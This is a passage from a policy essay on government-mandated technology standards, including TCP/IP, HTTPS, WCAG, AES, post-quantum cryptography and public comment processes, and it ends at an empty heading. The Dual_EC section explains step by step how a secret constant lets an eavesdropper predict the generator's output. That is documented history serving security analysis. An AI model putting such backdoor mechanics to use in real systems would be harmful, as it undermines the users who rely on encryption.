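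HTTPS had been in use for about twenty years when the US government required it on federal websites. In June 2015, after taking public comments on a draft, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ordered agencies to use it on every public site. New sites had to have it at launch, and existing ones had until 31 December 2016. Agencies also had to set up their sites so that browsers would refuse unencrypted connections. OMB encouraged HTTPS on internal networks but didn't require it.

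Two private efforts promoted encryption on the rest of the web at about the same time. Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015, offering free certificates and software to install and renew them automatically. In January 2017, Google's Chrome browser began labeling unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers. It extended the label to all unencrypted pages in July 2018.

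Firefox's usage data show that the share of pages its users loaded over HTTPS rose from about 40% in late 2015 to about 67% at the end of 2017 and 77% a year later. A few very popular sites have a large effect on this measure because it counts page loads, which is one reason it can be higher than the share of websites that use HTTPS.

The federal rule can't directly explain much of this rise, since government websites are a tiny part of the web. It did affect the agencies themselves, but some missed the deadline, so in October 2017 the Department of Homeland Security issued a binding order that repeated the requirement and gave agencies another 120 days. The rule may also have encouraged other organisations by showing that a large, old collection of websites could convert, but nobody has separated that effect from the effects of free certificates and browser warnings, which arrived within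 the same three years.

Google had more power over HTTPS adoption than any agency. It could warn millions of visitors to a site that didn't use HTTPS, without needing a law. Google's position was closer to ARPANET's in 1983 than to GOSIP's.

### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a browser setting that added a short signal to every request for a web page, asking the website and its advertisers not to track the user. In December 2010 staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, supported the idea. Browser makers soon added the setting, and in 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the web's standards, created a working group to define it. At a White House event in February 2012, the advertising industry's main alliance promised to honour such a signal.

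The signal was easy to send, but advertisers and privacy groups couldn't agree on what a website should do when it received one. They disagreed about what counted as tracking, and about whether a company could still collect data so long as it didn't use the data to target advertisements. The US government encouraged them to agree, but no law required companies to obey the signal, so advertisers would lose little by refusing.

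Microsoft then announced in 2012 that its next browser would turn the setting on by default. Advertisers objected that the signal would no longer express the user's choice. They also stood to lose a lot of money, because most people never change a default. The advertising alliance left the working group in September 2013. W3C closed the group in January 2019, saying that too few companies had adopted the specification and there was no sign that more planned to.

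A later signal, Global Privacy Control, had more success with the law. It launched in 2020 and is technically very similar, but California's privacy law already gave people a right to stop companies from selling their data, and the state's regulations require companies to treat such a signal as a use of that right. In August 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. We can't infer from one settlement how many companies comply, but the order of events fits Nottingham's argument. California's legislature had already decided the political question of what companies must stop doing, so the engineers only had to design a way for people to make the request.

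### Web accessibility

W3C published the first version of WCAG in 1999. Since 2008 the guidelines have consisted of testable criteria, grouped into three levels of strictness. At the middle level, for example, ordinary text must have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background, so that people with poor eyesight can read it.

The US rules for federal websites issued in December 2000 drew on the 1999 version of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), and Germany based a regulation on it in 2002. US federal agencies have had to meet the middle level of the 2008 version since January 2018. EU law applies similar requirements to public bodies through a European standard that incorporates WCAG. In 2024, the US Justice Department adopted a rule for state and local governments.

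Compliance with WCAG is still poor. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State University, runs an automated check of one million popular home pages every year. It found WCAG failures on 97.8% of them in 2019 and 94.8% in 2025, when the average page had 51 errors. Automated checks miss many problems, so the true failure rate is higher. But a page fails if even one image lacks a text description, and many failing pages are still mostly usable.

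The US government's own websites are a better test of the mandates than WebAIM's survey, because many of the sites in the survey belong to companies that no law specifically requires to follow WCAG. An assessment published in December 2023 found that less than 30% of agencies' most-viewed web pages, documents and other digital material fully met the accessibility standard they are legally required to follow.

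Technical difficulty probably doesn't explain this. About 96% of the errors that WebAIM detected in 2025 were of six types, such as faint text and missing image descriptions, and web developers know how to fix all six. But accessibility takes continual effort, because every new page or picture can introduce an error, whereas a site can convert to HTTPS once and let software renew the certificate. A website that fails WCAG also still works for most visitors, who never notice the errors. Disabled users can complain or, in some cases, sue, but this is slow and reaches only a small share of sites.

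### Do the cases support a rule?

| Standard | Who wrote it | Working products at the time? | What government required | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP | Researchers paid by the Defense Department | Yes, for several kinds of computer | Convert by 1 January 1983 or lose access to ARPANET | All of ARPANET converted, by about mid-1983 |
| OSI | ISO with the telephone standards committee | Few, and often expensive | US agencies had to specify it in network purchases from August 1990 | Agencies kept using TCP/IP; requirement dropped in May 1995 |
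| HTTPS | Netscape, a browser company, then the IETF | Yes, for about twenty years | All public federal websites by the end of 2016 | Most of the web converted, mainly for other reasons |
| Do Not Track | A W3C working group | In browsers, but few websites responded | Nothing | W3C closed the group in 2019 |
| WCAG | W3C | Yes | Public bodies and some companies must meet it | Most pages fail |

A mandate plausibly works when it follows proven products and the people it binds can comply. TCP/IP and HTTPS fit this rule. OSI's failure fits too, because GOSIP became compulsory before agencies could buy good products at a reasonable price. NIST listed the development of commercial products among GOSIP's objectives, so the government was using the mandate to create products rather than to spread ones that already worked.

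Being able to comply with a standard isn't enough when somebody else gets the benefit. The techniques in the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) work and website owners are able to use them, yet most don't. Do Not Track suggests the same problem, though it isn't a proper test because there was no mandate. Advertisers could have obeyed the signal and chose not to. The same problem held HTTPS back for years.

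The rule works better with another condition: someone must be able to detect non-compliance easily and impose consequences immediately. ARPANET's managers could disconnect a computer, and Chrome could display a warning. GOSIP had no check on whether agencies used what they had bought. Automated tools can detect many WCAG failures, but little usually happens to the website's owner afterwards. This condition comes from the same five cases it is meant to explain, so it needs testing on others before anyone relies on it. These cases are also well known, and mandates that worked or had no effect without attracting attention are less likely to have a written history.

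The successes had other causes too. Within a few years, the Defense Department both paid for TCP/IP software and ordered people to use it, so we can't say how well the order would have worked without the money. The size of the existing network also mattered, because a network is more useful when more people are already on it. Chiappa (2013) thought Russell's article focused too much on OSI's committees and too little on TCP/IP's head start. On this view, OSI might have lost even with cheap products and a well-run committee. HTTPS didn't face this problem because browsers already supported it, so a website could convert without waiting for others.

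Enforcement can also do harm when the government has chosen the wrong standard. The Defense Department knew TCP/IP better than any other buyer, and still decided to replace it. GOSIP's waivers and exceptions made it ineffective, but they also limited the harm it could do. If GOSIP had been enforced as strictly as the ARPANET deadline, federal agencies would have had to replace working networks with expensive, unfinished products.

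## What do encryption standards show about government as author?

With GOSIP, the US government chose among standards that other people had written. For encryption, it has usually written the standards itself. NIST and its predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, have published encryption standards for federal agencies since 1977, and much of the world uses them too. Their methods have ranged from adopting a secret design to running an open international contest, which lets us compare them.

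The National Security Agency (NSA) has been involved throughout. It protects the US government's secrets, which gives it a reason to strengthen encryption standards, but it also intercepts and decodes other people's communications, which gives it a reason to weaken them.

### DES and the Clipper chip

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977 scrambled data with a secret key 56 bits long. An attacker can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the work. IBM's earlier design, Lucifer, had used 128 bits, and the NSA argued for the shorter key. Some of the internal tables in IBM's design were also changed without public explanation, and outsiders suspected a hidden weakness.

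The suspicion about the tables turned out to be wrong. Academics later discovered a powerful way of breaking ciphers, called differential cryptanalysis, and realised that the new tables protected DES against it. But the short key was a weakness. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote in the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) that he knew of no technical justification for it. In the same review, Steven Lipner of Microsoft pointed out that a short key made DES easier to build into the chips of the time. In 1997 volunteers using thousands of computers found a DES key in 96 days. A year later a purpose-built machine did it in 56 hours (Smid, *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, 2021).

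Meanwhile, the government had made the mistrust worse. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls with a classified algorithm called SKIPJACK. Two agencies, one of them NIST, would each hold part of a master key, so that investigators with a court order could listen in. NIST published a standard for the system in 1994 but left out the classified details. The government let five outside experts examine SKIPJACK. They found no significant risk of a shortcut for breaking it, but this changed few minds. Then Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the part of the system that gave the government access, which was separate from SKIPJACK. Manufacturers also expected foreign customers to avoid products that the US government could unlock. By 2001 the government had virtually abandoned the idea.

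### How the AES competition worked

NIST still needed a replacement for DES. Smid, who was responsible for the project at NIST, writes that after Clipper, an algorithm the government had designed and evaluated itself would have had difficulty gaining acceptance. NIST decided to let outsiders design the new cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and try to break each other's designs.

NIST began by asking for comments on draft criteria, which it published in January 1997. At a workshop at its headquarters in April, 73 people discussed them. The participants wanted keys of 128 and 256 bits to be mandatory, so this time nobody could accuse the government of choosing a short key. Few academics came, so NIST held its later meetings alongside the cryptographers' own conferences.

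The formal call for algorithms followed in September 1997. Each entry had to include a full specification, working code and an analysis of known attacks, and its designers had to let everyone use the algorithm free of charge if it won. NIST had no money to pay for outside research, but it could offer prestige to the winner and a subject for papers to everyone else.

NIST received 21 entries for the Advanced Encryption Standard by the June 1998 deadline. Six were incomplete, which left 15 candidates from twelve countries (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001, *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*). That August, the designers presented the candidates to 200 people in California, some of whom immediately suggested attacks.

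By the second conference, in Rome in March 1999, researchers had claimed attacks on five of the 15 candidates. NIST asked the 180 participants which candidates should advance. Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, got 77 votes in favour and one against. LOKI97, an Australian entry, got one in favour and 86 against. NIST treated the vote as unofficial, but the five finalists it announced in August had the five best scores.

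The second round put more emphasis on the finalists' speed in hardware and drew 136 sets of public comments. The last conference, in New York in April 2000, had 230 attendees and a panel where the finalists' designers had to say which rival they would pick. Rijmen chose RC6, an American entry. The other four chose Rijndael, provided that it scrambled the data more times.

NIST then made the decision itself. Its staff considered giving each algorithm a numerical score, but according to Nechvatal and colleagues, many of the criteria were subjective and there was little agreement on how to weight them. The staff instead made an overall judgement, with security as the most important factor. In October 2000 they chose Rijndael, without the extra scrambling, largely because it performed well on everything from smart cards to large computers. After another round of comments on a draft, NIST announced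 the final standard in December 2001.

The NSA could have entered the competition but didn't. If it had won, the contest would have looked rigged. The NSA did test the finalists' performance in hardware, and NIST published the agency's report in May 2000.

By 2021, NIST's testing programme had validated more than 5,770 products and components that used AES, compared with fewer than 700 for DES. A 2018 study sponsored by NIST estimated the benefits of AES at about 29 times its costs, based on the 74 organisations that gave usable figures. Extrapolating to whole industries raised the ratio to nearly 2,000. The lower ratio is more trustworthy, because the higher one depends on the assumption that organisations that didn't answer benefited in the same way as those that did.

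In the competition, unlike in a normal comment period, each design had rivals. The rivals' designers were often the people best able to find a flaw in it, and they had a strong reason to look. When they found one, NIST could easily drop the candidate because it had others.

### The same method for post-quantum cryptography

A sufficiently large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the methods most computers use to agree on keys and sign documents. In 2016 NIST asked for comments on criteria for replacements and then called for entries. It accepted 69 candidates the following year, and by June 2021 it had narrowed them to seven finalists and eight alternates.

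Two of those 15 then failed badly. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, showed that he could break the smallest version of Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. In July NIST chose four other algorithms to standardise and kept four more, including SIKE, for further study. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, published an attack that broke the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core.

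Cryptographers had been studying the idea behind SIKE since 2011, which shows that even a decade of open analysis can miss a fatal flaw. The competition still worked, because NIST had held SIKE back and nobody had to replace a standard. The risk of such a flaw also helps explain why NIST wanted several winners this time, based on different mathematics.

NIST issued the first three standards on 13 August 2024, one for agreeing on keys and two for digital signatures. In June 2026, NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* page (2017, since updated) still listed a fourth as in development. In March 2025, NIST chose HQC, another algorithm for agreeing on keys, and SecurityWeek reported that the final version was due in 2027. NIST is also still looking for more signature algorithms.

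Replacing the old methods will take longer. A signature under one of the new standards takes up 2,420 bytes, according to slides by Regenscheid (2026) of NIST, while a common elliptic-curve method needs only 64. NIST first published its plan for retiring the old methods in November 2024 and still listed it as a draft in 2026.

### How someone could predict Dual_EC

While NIST was winning praise for AES, it was also working with the NSA on a standard for generating random numbers. Computers use random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys, however good the cipher is. A generator starts from a secret number, called its state, and repeatedly does two calculations, one to produce the output and one to produce the next state. The output should reveal nothing about the state.

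The NSA contributed a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual_EC for short. It used an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points mathematicians can add together, and two fixed points on it, *P* and *Q*, that anyone could look up. If *s* is the current state, and *x*( ) means the horizontal coordinate of a point, then:

$$\text{output} = x(sQ)\ \text{with 16 bits removed}, \qquad \text{next state} = x(sP)$$

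Here *sQ* means *Q* added to itself *s* times. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from *sQ* to *s*, and this is what should keep the state secret. But suppose that whoever chose the constants first picked a secret number *d* and then set *P* = *dQ*. In that case:

$$x(sP) = x(s \cdot dQ) = x(d \cdot sQ)$$

An eavesdropper who knows *d* and sees one output can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. For each one, they reconstruct *sQ* and multiply it by *d*, which gives a candidate for the next state. They check the candidates against a little more output to find the right one, and can then predict every later number. They can often get this output because many protocols send some random numbers unencrypted.

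The constants look the same whether or not somebody knows *d*. Choosing them through a public random procedure would have shown that nobody knew *d*, but the NSA supplied the constants itself and said only that it had generated them in a secure, classified way.

### What happened to the warnings

Dual_EC went into two standards at about the same time: one from X9, a standards committee for the American financial industry, and NIST's own guideline, published in 2006. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven who took part in the 2014 review, recounts that NIST staff asked the company Cygnacom in October 2004 where the constants came from, and the company replied that the NSA had said not to talk about it.

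By 2005 the X9 committee, which included NIST, knew that a backdoor was possible. Two cryptographers had applied for a patent that described the secret number as an "escrow key" and explained how to choose constants without one. In 2006 other researchers showed that Dual_EC's output wasn't quite random. NIST could have fixed this by removing more bits from each output. That would also have made the backdoor impractical, because an eavesdropper would have had too many possibilities to try. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

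NIST let users generate their own constants, but its guideline recommended the NSA's, and products had to include those to pass NIST's tests. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, presented the possible backdoor at a major conference, and the security writer Bruce Schneier publicised it in *Wired*. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the algorithm. NIST validated more than 50 software and hardware modules that included Dual_EC, and some versions of BSAFE, a commercial encryption library, used it by default.

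NIST's staff later admitted to the reviewers that they had asked whether they thought Dual_EC had a backdoor, when they should have asked whether to standardise something that could have one. NIST had no experts in elliptic curves at the time and relied on the NSA. The NSA also argued that the Defense Department already used Dual_EC and that changing it would waste existing investment. Preneel found this argument very weak. Two devices don't need the same random number generator to communicate, so NIST could have allowed new constants without breaking existing systems.

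Outsiders had a chance to comment and found both problems, so the failure wasn't a lack of public consultation. But Dual_EC was one of four generators in the guideline, and keeping it didn't require dropping another. Felten thought standards committees often accept a proposal if one determined member wants it and it "seems harmless".

### The 2013 disclosures and the review

In September 2013 news organisations reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. One document described a programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and influence standards. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* summarises the reports as claiming that the NSA had used its influence over NIST to put a backdoor into Dual_EC. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the algorithm, and later removed it.

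The claim is probably true, though nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency knows *d*. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a backdoor. Lipner saw no clear signs that NIST or the NSA had deliberately tried to weaken the algorithm. Preneel concluded that NIST had been negligent, but he hadn't seen enough internal documents to say whether it was complicit.

A backdoor like this also endangers people the NSA has no wish to harm. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks disclosed that someone had tampered with its firewall software. Outside researchers found that the intruder had replaced the *Q* in Juniper's version of Dual_EC, which would have let whoever chose the new *Q* decrypt customers' traffic.

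In 2014, NIST's outside advisory committee asked seven experts, including Felten, Lipner and Preneel, to review NIST's encryption work. The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, document its decisions openly and use open competitions where appropriate. It thought NIST should still ask the NSA for advice, but had to be able to assess that advice and reject it.

Some of the individual experts went further. Preneel wanted a public record of every comment from the NSA. Lipner wanted NIST to rule out any constant whose origin it couldn't explain, and Felten wanted it, where possible, to design standards that made a backdoor technically impossible. Several also wanted NIST to publish less or pay for independent reviews, because it was producing more documents than outside cryptographers had time to check.

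They disagreed about who should settle disputes between NIST and the NSA. A 1989 agreement had let either agency take a disagreement to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and NIST couldn't act until it was resolved. If the agreement gave the NSA a veto, Felten thought that was inappropriate. A 2010 agreement dropped this procedure but still required a joint group to review NIST's work before publication. Lipner wanted NIST to take disputes to the White House, which could weigh security against trade and the country's reputation. Ellen Richey of Visa opposed appeals to higher levels of government unless everyone involved cared only about technical merit.

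NIST accepted much of the criticism. In a presentation titled *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, NIST cryptographer Kelsey (2015) promised that the agency would name NSA staff as authors when they had helped write a document, and would publish an answer to every public comment. But he doubted that new procedures would be enough to prevent another Dual_EC. He put more weight on having independent experts and a different culture at NIST, which are harder for outsiders to check.

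### How the IETF responded to surveillance

In 1999, IETF participants debated whether its protocols should include features to help governments wiretap. In RFC 2804, published in May 2000, the IETF said it would not consider such requirements when writing standards, because wiretapping laws differ between countries and extra ways into a system make it more complicated and so less secure. The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping was right or wrong, and it encouraged people who designed wiretapping features elsewhere to publish them so that others could look for flaws.

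After the Snowden disclosures, the IETF went further. RFC 7258, published in May 2014, says that mass monitoring is a technical attack, regardless of who does it or why, and that protocol designers should make it harder where possible. Working groups have to be able to explain how they considered such monitoring. The RFC doesn't ban any particular design, but someone who raises surveillance as an objection no longer has to argue that it is relevant.

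The IETF still allowed people who worked for the NSA to take part. One of them co-chaired a cryptography research group in its sister organisation, the Internet Research Task Force. In January 2014 the head of the research task force rejected a request to remove him, saying that a chair had little more influence over the technical work than anyone else.

If one standards body rejects a proposal, another may still publish a standard that meets the same demand. The 2018 version of the protocol behind HTTPS dropped a method that let anyone with a server's private key decrypt recorded traffic. Some banks and other companies wanted to keep a way to inspect traffic on their own networks, but the IETF didn't adopt their proposals. The European standards body ETSI then published a variant of the protocol that allowed this inspection.

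### How much of this carries over to AI?

An open competition works for ciphers because a good cipher stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Anyone can download the specification, try to break the cipher, and check whether someone else's attack works.

A test of whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon is very different. Some testers keep their questions secret because publishing them could spread dangerous information and let developers train their models on them. The most important models to test may also be unreleased, in which case outsiders need the developer's permission to test them. The results are also harder to interpret, because a model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found the right way to bring it out.

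These competitions are also slow. AES took almost five years and the post-quantum project is still going after ten, whereas AI companies replace their models within months. A competition would therefore make more sense for things that outlast a single model, such as a method for reporting test results or a way to verify which AI agent sent a message. Outsiders can look for flaws in both without seeing dangerous test questions or unreleased models.

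Clipper is probably the closest precedent for testing that has to stay secret. The government chose a few trusted experts to review SKIPJACK, and as far as anyone knows their conclusions were right. But their review didn't reassure people who couldn't check it, and it didn't cover the part of Clipper that failed. An AI agency that uses cleared experts should let them examine the whole testing process, including how testers get access to the model and who decides what counts as a pass.

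The agency could also borrow the idea of constants that people can verify. Before a test, it could publish a digital fingerprint of its secret questions, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. Once it retired the questions, trusted outsiders could check them against the fingerprint. It could publish its reasons for the pass mark straight away. These steps would make it harder to change the questions quietly to suit a developer or another agency, though they would not show that the questions were good.

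### Should security agencies be in the room?

The law requires NIST to consult the NSA on information security standards, which NIST says is meant to coordinate their work and avoid conflicting standards. NIST's AI testing centre also works with the NSA. AI standards could involve much the same conflict of interest as encryption standards. A security service that learns how to make a widely used model misbehave might rather exploit the weakness than have a standard fix it. It might also want developers to build the hacking abilities that a safety standard is meant to limit.

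But a standards agency would lose valuable expertise by excluding security agencies. The NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis long before academics did, and it later found a way to improve the Secure Hash Algorithm, another of NIST's standards. Governments also hold much of the detailed knowledge about nuclear weapons and serious cyberattacks, and a lot of it is classified. A standards agency without that knowledge could write AI tests that miss the most dangerous abilities. Even Preneel, who ideally wanted to end the legal duty to coordinate with the NSA, thought its advice could be very useful.

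A standards agency has difficulty handling advice that it can't repeat. During the AES competition, NIST's staff worried that the NSA might report a classified weakness in one of the candidates. They would have had to reject the candidate without giving a reason or keep it and hope that the NSA was wrong. Smid writes that the two agencies discussed the problem and found no good solution, and that luckily it never came up. The same problem could arise often with tests of dangerous AI capabilities.

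## How do government requests for comments work, and do comments change the result?

NIST had no legal duty to answer warnings about Dual_EC because the algorithm was part of a guideline. An agency that writes guidance can mostly treat public comments as it likes, but one that writes a binding regulation has to respond to a serious warning or risk losing in court.

### When an agency has to answer

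The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how federal agencies make most binding rules. Yackee (2019), in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, describes the usual steps. The agency publishes a proposed rule, along with the legal authority, reasoning and evidence for it. Anyone may send written comments. The agency reviews them and issues a final rule, which binds people much as a law does. The public has a right to comment, but the agency doesn't have to change the rule in response.

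The courts have made this right more valuable by requiring agencies to respond to significant comments. If an agency ignores one, the people affected can sue, and a judge can strike down the rule as arbitrary. The Supreme Court has said that a comment must be material enough to require a response. Evidence that the agency has underestimated the cost by half probably meets that test, while "I oppose this rule" probably doesn't. The agency can still reject the evidence if it gives a good reason.

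None of this applies to a request for information, because an agency that is only asking questions isn't making a rule. The Act also exempts general statements of policy from the comment procedure, and guidance like NIST's is voluntary. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), NIST promised to consider all relevant comments that arrived on time. It said only that they "may inform" its work and didn't promise to answer them.

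### The life of a request

A request begins with a notice in the Federal Register. The notice on AI agents gave the legal authority, background, a deadline and 24 questions under five topics. NIST picked out nine questions for people who didn't have time to answer them all.

Replies go into a docket, a numbered public file on a government website. NIST said it would post them unredacted and warned people to leave out confidential business information. This openness limits what the agency can learn, because a company that has found a serious weakness in its own product has a reason not to describe it there.

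The agency's staff then sort the replies and look for common themes, and they may write a draft. They can publish the draft for a second round of comments, revise it and issue the final text. An agency that has only asked for information can stop after the first round and publish nothing.

The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs also reviews major regulations, once before the agency proposes them and again before it finalizes them. Yackee cites research that found the text of contentious rules from 2005 to 2011 changed by 18% on average during the final review. Some changes that appear after a comment period therefore come from the White House.

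### Consultations in the EU and the UK

The European Commission usually consults in several rounds. Before drafting a law, it publishes a call for evidence, normally open for four weeks, and for important proposals it adds a 12-week questionnaire. It then publishes a summary of the replies. People get another eight weeks to comment after the Commission adopts its proposal, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments can still rewrite the text after that. The Commission's own guidelines set these periods, so someone whose comment it ignores will usually find it hard to challenge the result in court.

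British courts are stricter in one respect. A public body that chooses to consult must do it properly, even if no law required a consultation. It has to ask while its plans can still change, explain them well enough for people to respond, allow enough time and consider the answers conscientiously. In 2007 a judge ruled that the government's consultation on new nuclear power stations was unlawful, partly because it had given people too little information about costs and waste. The government held another consultation and then approved the power stations.

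### The Cybersecurity Framework

NIST developed its best-known voluntary guidance on software security through requests for comments. In February 2013, after a cybersecurity bill failed in the Senate, President Obama signed Executive Order 13636, directing NIST to work with industry on a voluntary framework for reducing cyber risks to power, water, communications and other critical systems.

NIST published a request for information on 26 February, asking how organisations were managing risk and which standards and practices they were using. It received 244 responses and posted them online. It also published an initial analysis of the common themes for people to read before the next workshop.

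NIST held five workshops that year and released an early version of the framework on 1 July, shortly before the third. In October it published a fuller draft and opened a 45-day comment period, according to the notice announcing NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework* (2014). The final version came out on 12 February 2014, exactly a year after the executive order.

The framework divided security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For each, it listed results an organisation should aim for, such as an up-to-date inventory of its devices, and cited existing standards that explained how to achieve them. NIST was mostly organising practices that companies already had, which helps explain how it finished in a year.

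The clearest change between the October draft and the final version concerned privacy. The draft had a long appendix on protecting privacy and civil liberties, with separate advice for each type of security work. Many commenters said that the appendix didn't reflect what companies did and might discourage them from using the framework. In response, NIST replaced it with a shorter, more general section, which privacy campaigners might not consider an improvement.

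NIST continued to request comments after publishing the framework. In August 2014 it issued another request, about users' experience, and held a sixth workshop. A third request in December 2015 drew 105 responses, which NIST used in the revised version, *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2018).

The number of organisations using the framework is harder to establish. Gartner, a market research firm, estimated that 30% of US organisations used it in 2015. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that only two of the nine federal agencies responsible for protecting critical industries had developed ways to measure its use. The framework may well have improved security, but the government didn't collect the evidence that would show it.

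Meanwhile, the framework became less voluntary. In 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it. A 2018 Ohio law gave businesses a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably followed the framework or another recognised one. In 2022 the Commerce Department required internet providers seeking money from a $42 billion broadband programme to have a security plan based on the framework. A provider that ignored the 2013 request because the framework would be voluntary might now have to follow a text it never commented on.

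### Do comments change the text?

Final rules often differ from the drafts, but it's hard to tell whether comments caused the changes. An agency may have changed its mind for its own reasons, or because someone lobbied it in private. A comment that happened to ask for the same change will then look influential.

Wording offers better evidence, because an agency is less likely to arrive at a commenter's phrasing by chance. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments to 44 US agencies from 2016 to 2026 and used language models to match them with the rules. Among comments that matched a provision the agency had added, 26% had wording that went directly into the rule, compared with about 11% for provisions the agency had modified. Human reviewers upheld 80% of a sample of these findings. But the percentages exclude comments about unchanged provisions, so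 the share of all comments that have any effect must be much smaller.

Fan and Yao (2026) give more reason for caution in *Who Gets Heeded?*, which splits 36 rulemakings by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) into individual obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties. The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. Among obligations within the same rule, however, the difference was smaller and could have been chance (odds ratio 1.54, 95% confidence interval 0.83 to 2.87). Controversial rules may both attract more comments and need more revision. Most of the obligations that the EPA revised had received no comments.

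Agencies grant small requests more often than large ones. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* examined rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Agencies granted more than half of the requests that only sought clearer language, but granted requests to change the policy itself significantly less often.

An agency may discuss a comment without intending to act on it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no corresponding change to the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies cite comments to build a record they can defend in court.

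These studies are about binding rules that the agency has already drafted. A request for information comes earlier. *Understanding commenter influence during agency rule development*, by Naughton, Schmid and colleagues, covers a closer case. They studied 36 Department of Transportation rules that began with a call for comments before any rule was proposed, and almost 500 of the comments. They argue that commenters at this stage help to set the agenda. If they are right, answering a voluntary request may be more worthwhile than its weak legal status suggests, because the agency hasn't yet committed to a text.

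### Whose comments count

The best-known evidence that business has more influence than other commenters comes from Yackee and Yackee (2006), one of whom also wrote the 2019 review. They analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters influenced the content of the final rules, and they had more influence when they sent a larger share of the comments. The Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, describes what appears to be the same study and reports that businesses sent 57% of the comments, governments 19% and everyone else 22%.

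The duty to answer significant comments may add to this advantage. A judge is more likely to fault an agency for ignoring a detailed technical argument than a general complaint, and detailed arguments are expensive to write. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes research on 90 EPA proceedings about toxic substances, in which regulated companies wrote the vast majority of the comments detailed enough to need an answer.

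Comments on AI look somewhat different. Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. After adjusting for comment length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, and universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. This counts against the idea that companies dominate by supplying most of the evidence. But they measured evidence by counting references to sources, and a company's unpublished test results could be more useful to an agency than a long bibliography. They also didn't test whose evidence the agencies used.

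### Form letters and fake comments

Campaign groups often ask their supporters to send an agency the same letter. In *Lost in the Flood?*, Balla, Beck and colleagues compared 1,049 of these campaigns, on 22 EPA rules, with a sample of 417 comments from companies and other organisations. Where they could trace the EPA's responses, the agency had mentioned about 80% of the campaigns and about 80% of the organisations' comments at least once. But it mentioned the average organisation's comment 14 times and the average campaign only three times.

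Balla and colleagues also checked whether the final rule had moved in the direction each comment wanted on matters such as deadlines and the number of companies covered. On average, it had done so on 42% of the points organisations raised and 26% of those campaigns raised. The gap was not statistically significant in one of their three models. It may also be due mostly to who commented, not to the use of form letters, since most campaigns came from groups that wanted stricter rules, while regulated companies and their associations sent 81% of the organisations' comments.

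Large numbers of comments can still be useful in politics. In 2015 the head of the EPA told the Senate that 87.1% of more than a million comments supported a proposed rule on water pollution. About 90% of the comments were form letters. Brookings' *More than spam?* suggests that comment campaigns can also attract press attention and help a group show its members that it is working for them.

Some comments are filed under the names of people who never wrote them. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. About 8.5 million came from a campaign that broadband companies paid for, and a single college student apparently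 sent another 7.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

The broadband companies' campaign collected personal details through websites that offered gift cards, product samples and an e-book of chicken recipes. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reported that three marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud.

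The fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome. The student's fake comments opposed the repeal, so there were millions on each side, and the FCC's chairman had announced his plan before the comment period opened. The FCC also relied on far fewer comments than it received. Spangher and colleagues cite earlier work that found about 1,200 links between the FCC's responses and particular comments. But the fraud attributed views to millions of people who hadn't expressed them, and it made the totals useless as a measure of public opinion.

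### Comments that AI writes and sorts

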